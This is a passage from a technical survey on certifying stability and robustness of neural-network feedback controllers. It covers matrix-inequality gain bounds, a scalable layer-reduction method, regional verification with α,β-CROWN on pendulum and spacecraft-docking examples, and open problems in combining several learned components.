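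They applied the method to a pendulum balanced upright by a network with two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons. The motor can supply at most 0.7 Nm, slightly less than the 0.74 Nm that gravity exerts on the pendulum when it is horizontal. The torque from gravity depends on sin θ, where θ is the pendulum's angle. Because sin θ is not linear, they treat the difference θ − sin θ as an uncertain component of the plant. For angles up to 0.73 radians (42°), that difference is between 0 and 0.087θ. An extended version of the inequality covers such components, as well as time delays and unmodelled dynamics, and still produces an ellipsoid of safe starting points.

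### Reducing the inequality to the last two layers

The matrix in this approach has at least one row for every neuron, so it becomes too large for deep networks. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler, Dullerud and Hu reduce the size of this matrix while keeping more information about the network than its Lipschitz bound provides. Their method compares pairs of trajectories and does not need an equilibrium, which may shift or disappear when the network has biases.

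The loop contains the plant, the network and an uncertain component, and it is subject to a disturbance d. The aim is to limit how strongly d affects a chosen output e. A number g is an incremental gain bound if, for any two trajectories,

Σ|Δe|² ≤ g² Σ|Δd|² + (a term for different starting states),

with sums over all time steps up to any chosen time. The full matrix inequality adds up the change in storage, |Δe|² − g²|Δd|², the inequality for the uncertain component and the weighted slope inequalities of all neurons, and requires the total to be negative.

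The plant interacts with the network only through the network's input and output. One can therefore split the large inequality by introducing a supply rate for the network as a whole,

s(Δξ, Δw) = −ΔξᵀY_1Δξ − 2ΔξᵀY_3Δw − ΔwᵀY_2Δw,

where w is the network's output and ξ combines the plant's state, the disturbance and the signals from the uncertain component. One inequality, which contains only the network, proves that s ≥ 0. The other contains only the plant and the uncertain component, and proves the gain bound for any network with s ≥ 0. The split loses nothing if the matrices Y_1, Y_2 and Y_3 are free.

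The small-gain test is the special case Y_1 = −I, Y_2 = I/L² and Y_3 = 0, where s ≥ 0 is the Lipschitz inequality. In the scalar example, the successful certificate corresponds to Y_1 = 0, Y_2 = 0.8 and Y_3 = −0.4, where the cross term Y_3 encodes the sign of the feedback. Cross terms matter at the boundary with the plant because the output returns to the input. Between the layers of a fully connected network, they add nothing to what an interface matrix already provides.

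The network's inequality still contains every layer. To shrink it, the method runs the forward recursion of ECLipsE, starting from −Y_1 instead of the identity matrix. A scalable Lipschitz algorithm fixes the multipliers of all layers except the last. The cross term links the network's input directly to its output, so the recursion also needs a second matrix to track this link as it eliminates the layers in between. The size of the remaining inequality depends on the plant, the uncertain component and the widths of the last two layers. For a one-dimensional plant and 100 layers of 50 neurons, the matrix shrinks from 5,004 rows to 104.

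This reduction can loosen the bound, because the Lipschitz algorithm chooses most of the multipliers without considering how the plant responds to the network's output. The method compensates by repeating three steps for a proposed gain bound g:

1. With Y_1 fixed, compute the multipliers of all layers except the last.
2. With these multipliers fixed, choose the last layer's multipliers, Y_2, Y_3 and the plant's storage function jointly.
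3. With the multipliers, Y_2 and Y_3 fixed, improve Y_1 and the storage function.

If the inequalities hold after step 2 or step 3, g is certified. Otherwise the next round starts from the new Y_1, so the weights on the network's input now reflect the plant. Step 3 never makes the violation worse, but repeating step 1 can, because the Lipschitz algorithm doesn't minimise that violation. If ten rounds fail, the result is "unknown", since the full inequality might still have a solution.

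### Gain bounds for networks with up to 5,000 layers

The experiments use two artificial plants, one with a single state and one with five, and networks with 50 neurons per layer. The table gives some of the certified gain bounds, where smaller is better. The algorithms LipDiff, ECLipsE and ECLipsE-GC supply the multipliers or the Lipschitz bound.

| Method | 1 state, 60 layers | 1 state, 100 layers | 1 state, 5,000 layers | 5 states, 60 layers | 5 states, 100 layers | 5 states, 5,000 layers |
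|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 6.41 | out of memory | out of memory | 7.68 | out of memory | out of memory |
| Small gain, LipDiff | 7.14 | 7.35 | out of memory | 9.20 | 9.72 | out of memory |
| Small gain, ECLipsE | 7.39 | 7.67 | over 1 hour | 10.58 | 10.81 | over 1 hour |
| Small gain, ECLipsE-GC | 8.11 | 9.47 | 7.61 | 10.73 | 11.40 | 10.29 |
| Alternating, LipDiff | 6.46 | 6.49 | out of memory | 7.75 | 7.98 | out of memory |
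| Alternating, ECLipsE | 6.55 | 6.74 | over 1 hour | 7.90 | 8.18 | over 1 hour |
| Alternating, ECLipsE-GC | 7.03 | 7.88 | 6.92 | 8.54 | 8.75 | 7.72 |

At 60 layers, the alternating method with LipDiff closes 93% of the gap between the small-gain test and the full program for the first plant, and 95% for the second. With ECLipsE-GC, it closes 64% and 72%. A chordal decomposition of the full program gives the same bounds but also runs out of memory at 80 layers and above on a laptop with 16 GB.

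Part of the improvement probably comes from both plants responding only to the sum of the network's 50 output values. The small-gain test has to cover the case where the whole output difference lies in the direction that changes this sum most. The sum then changes by √50, or about 7, times the length of the difference. A matrix Y_2 can limit differences in that direction separately.

For the one-state plant, a good Lipschitz algorithm matters more than the alternating updates. At 100 layers, the small-gain test with LipDiff gives 7.35, while the alternating method with ECLipsE-GC gives 7.88. For the five-state plant, the small-gain test gives the higher value, 9.72, and the alternating method gives 8.75.

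These results also show that LipDiff can work on deep networks. The small-gain test uses only the network's Lipschitz bound, so LipDiff must have found a smaller bound than ECLipsE at 100 layers. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests on deep random networks, however, LipDiff's bounds were far larger than the product bound. The paper doesn't describe how the weights were generated, so it is unclear whether the weights or the solver settings explain the difference.

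The paper plots run times for smaller networks, with 20 neurons per layer and up to 120 layers, and describes the alternating method as comparable in speed to the small-gain test. Each reported time covers one verification run at the final value of g. Finding that value takes many such runs, with g decreasing until certification fails.

In a third experiment, a standard linear controller steers one spacecraft to dock with another, and a tanh network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons adds a correction. The thrust in each direction may differ from the commanded value by up to 5%. The full program certifies a gain of 1.15 from thrust disturbances to position and velocity. The alternating method gives 1.23 with LipDiff and 1.38 to 1.48 with the other algorithms, compared with 1.79 to 2.10 for the small-gain test. The experiment shows that the alternating method works on a plausible control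 problem, but not that it is necessary there, because the network is small enough for the full program.

### What the global certificate requires

These certificates hold for all starting states, but they apply only to plants that are already stable without the network. This is because the slope interval from 0 to 1 includes activation functions with slope 0 everywhere, which make the network's output constant, and convergence must be guaranteed even in that case. The docking experiment meets the stability requirement because the linear controller stabilises the spacecraft and the network only adds a correction, but the loop 1.2x − 0.8 tanh(x) does not meet it.

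Trajectories can also converge to each other without settling at a point. The paper constructs a loop in which the network outputs a constant b and the plant's gain alternates, so that x⁺ is 0.7x + b at even steps and 0.6x + b at odd steps. Any two trajectories approach each other, and the matrix inequality has a solution, but for b = 1 every trajectory ends up alternating between about 2.76 and 2.93. If one trajectory does converge to a point, all the others converge to the same point.

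### Regional guarantees from a direct verifier

For an unstable plant, one can instead prove a guarantee on a bounded set. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) do this in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, using α,β-CROWN, the direct verifier described earlier. They call a system robustly dissipative on a set if, for every allowed disturbance and model error, every trajectory that starts in the set stays there and satisfies the dissipativity inequality.

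The verifier works with the known parts of the system as they are, including the sine in the pendulum's equation and the limit on the motor's torque. Only the unknown part needs a quadratic inequality. For example, if that part adds a torque w of at most 25% of the commanded torque v, then w = 0.25tv for some t between −1 and 1. The verifier can then search a bounded box of states, disturbances and values of t.

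Training adjusts the controller, the storage function and the multipliers together. The storage function is a quadratic function multiplied by a factor from a second neural network, so its level sets need not be ellipsoids. Projected gradient descent searches for states and disturbances that violate either condition, and the training loss penalises these violations. When the search finds none for several rounds, the algorithm enlarges the region, using simulated trajectories to decide how far. This technique comes from *Two‑Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025).

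In two pendulum experiments, Junnarkar and colleagues measured the area of the certified region in the plane of angle and angular velocity. One experiment requires a gain of at most 100 from a torque disturbance to the pendulum's state. The other requires stability when the torque may be wrong by 25%. Times are in minutes, measured on a desktop computer with a graphics processor.

| Method | Area, gain bound | Time | Area, uncertain torque | Time |
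|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and storage function | 8.2 | 9 | 6.0 | 21 |
| Trained storage function | 10.8 | 36 | 7.1 | 106 |
| Trained controller and storage function | 12.5 | 32 | 8.1 | 115 |

The largest region is 78 times the size of the one found with matrix inequalities. Most of that gain comes from the verification method, which alone enlarges the region 51-fold, and training adds another 52%. The comparison probably understates what matrix inequalities can do, because the baseline fixes the shape of the ellipsoid in advance and optimises only its size, whereas Yin and colleagues optimise both.

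The required gain of 100 is loose, because at the largest allowed disturbance, 0.075 Nm, it permits a root-mean-square deviation of 7.5 in combined units of radians and radians per second. The guarantee that the pendulum stays in the region is therefore more informative than the gain bound.

The proof also has two gaps. First, the verifier checks only a box around the certified set, and the size of this box comes from sampled points plus a small margin, so part of the set could lie outside it. The construction of the storage function could provide a box guaranteed to contain the set. In the gain experiment, the neural factor never falls below ½, so the set V ≤ ρ lies inside the ellipsoid on which the quadratic part is at most 2ρ. Second, the verifier skips a neighbourhood of the equilibrium with a radius of about 0.03, because it can prove only strict inequalities.

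Even without these gaps, the guarantee would cover only trajectories that start in the certified set and disturbances below a fixed size, and it would measure deviations from one equilibrium. The global certificate covers every starting state and compares any two trajectories, even under different disturbances. However, the regional method can handle a plant that is unstable without its controller. The verified controller has only 2 internal states and 8 neurons, while the largest network in the global experiments has 250,000 neurons.

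Dissipativity can also provide the controller itself. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity*, train networks to represent the plant's storage function and the state-dependent matrices Q, S and R of its supply rate

xᵀQx + 2xᵀSu + uᵀRu,

where u is the control input. Completing the square shows that the control u = −R⁻¹Sᵀx makes the supply as small as possible. If this minimum is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium, the storage falls along every trajectory and the loop is stable. The same controller stabilises any plant with the same storage function and supply rate. A logical solver checks the conditions on a bounded set, so this guarantee is regional too.

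### Several learned components

Real systems may contain more than one network, for example one that estimates the state from camera images and another that chooses the action. None of these works certifies such a pipeline by giving each network its own supply rate and combining the supply rates.

Some related methods solve parts of the problem. *Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Control for Interconnected Systems* trains neural certificates for string stability, the property that disturbances don't grow as they pass along a chain of systems, such as a line of vehicles with learned controllers. *Stable Modular Control via Contraction Theory for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constrains the networks' Jacobians and combines control modules in ways that preserve stability. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* proves separate statements about parts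 of one large network, which differs from combining several networks with a plant.

The mathematics could be extended to systems with two networks. Two networks in series form one deeper network if nothing nonlinear lies between them, and the existing inequalities cover that case. If the plant lies between them, the global method could treat one network as the uncertain component and describe it by its Lipschitz bound. The certificate would then lose the sign of that network's feedback, as the small-gain test does, because the bound is a single number. Giving each network its own matrices Y_1, Y_2 and Y_3 would avoid this loss, but nobody has yet reported how well such a certificate would work.
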